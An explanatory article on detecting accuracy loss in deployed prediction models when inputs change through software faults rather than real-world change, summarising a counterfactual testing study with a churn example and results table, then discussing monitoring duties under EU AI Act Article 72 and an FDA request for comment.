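Sometimes inputs change because of a software fault, not because the world has changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will fail to renew. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less, and more of them will leave. But a program may instead have failed to match some users with their listening history and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case those users are as likely to stay as before.

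The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but the effects on the model and the repairs differ. The software fault affects the model much as concept drift would, because a recorded zero no longer means what it used to, although listeners' real behaviour predicts renewal as well as before.

Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels assume one explanation for why the data changed. Importance weighting treats the change as a new population and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport treats it as a change in how the system records the same people, so it keeps the old labels and moves the inputs. Leest and colleagues simulated each cause and measured how far the estimates were from the model's true F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

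| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true. When it was false, the estimate was worse than simply assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues propose identifying faults in the current data and reproducing them in an old, labelled dataset. Many data systems already record whether a match succeeded, how old a stored value is, or which version of a program produced it. If the logs show that age is now missing for 60% of users, the engineers delete age from 60% of the old cases. They then reweight those cases to resemble current users, comparing the two groups only on inputs that the fault didn't affect. They run the model on the adjusted dataset to estimate its current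 accuracy, then run it again with one fault undone to estimate how much that repair would help.

In tests on 15 datasets with simulated faults, the new method was usually the best, but not always. On subscriber data with missing values, assuming no change gave an average error of 0.112 in the estimated F1 score, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.068 for the new method. On loan default data with missing values, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1.

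In most of these tests, the researchers assumed that the engineers had already identified every fault. In a harder test, they introduced four faults at once and gave the method information about only some of them. When it had information about one of the four, it still estimated current accuracy better than importance weighting did on every dataset and measure.

They also followed the subscription model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, user profiles failed to load for many subscribers. That fault would look alarming on a dashboard, but repairing it would have gained little. Repairing a change in how the system coded payment types would have gained the most. In week 12, restoring outdated listening data would even have lowered the F1 score.

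In week 8, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and the method missed it. The simulated faults did not cause the drop, which also occurred without them. The share of subscribers who left had almost doubled in a week. Leest and colleagues did not establish why, but a change in people's reasons for leaving that doesn't show in the recorded inputs would have this effect, and no method could detect such a change without current labels.

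### Who has to watch

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor the system throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a written plan, actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the accuracy rules in Article 15. Organisations that use the system have a separate duty to monitor its operation and tell the provider about risks.

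Article 72 itself applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. If the proposed postponement of the high-risk rules goes ahead, providers will have no practical duty under Article 72 until those rules take effect, which could be as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Act sets no maximum detection delay or false alarm rate. Solozobov points out that neither the Act nor American guidance for banks explains how to monitor a system whose labels have not arrived. A provider could have a monitoring plan, compare input distributions every week and keep records, and still be unable to detect concept drift.

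On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. It asked which measures manufacturers and hospitals track, where their data come from, and what makes them respond to a change. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request did not itself require any monitoring.

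For a device like a sepsis alarm, the manufacturer knows how the model works, but the hospital has the patient records and employs the doctors who could label a random sample of them. A monitor that uses labels therefore works only if both cooperate and someone pays for the doctors' time.
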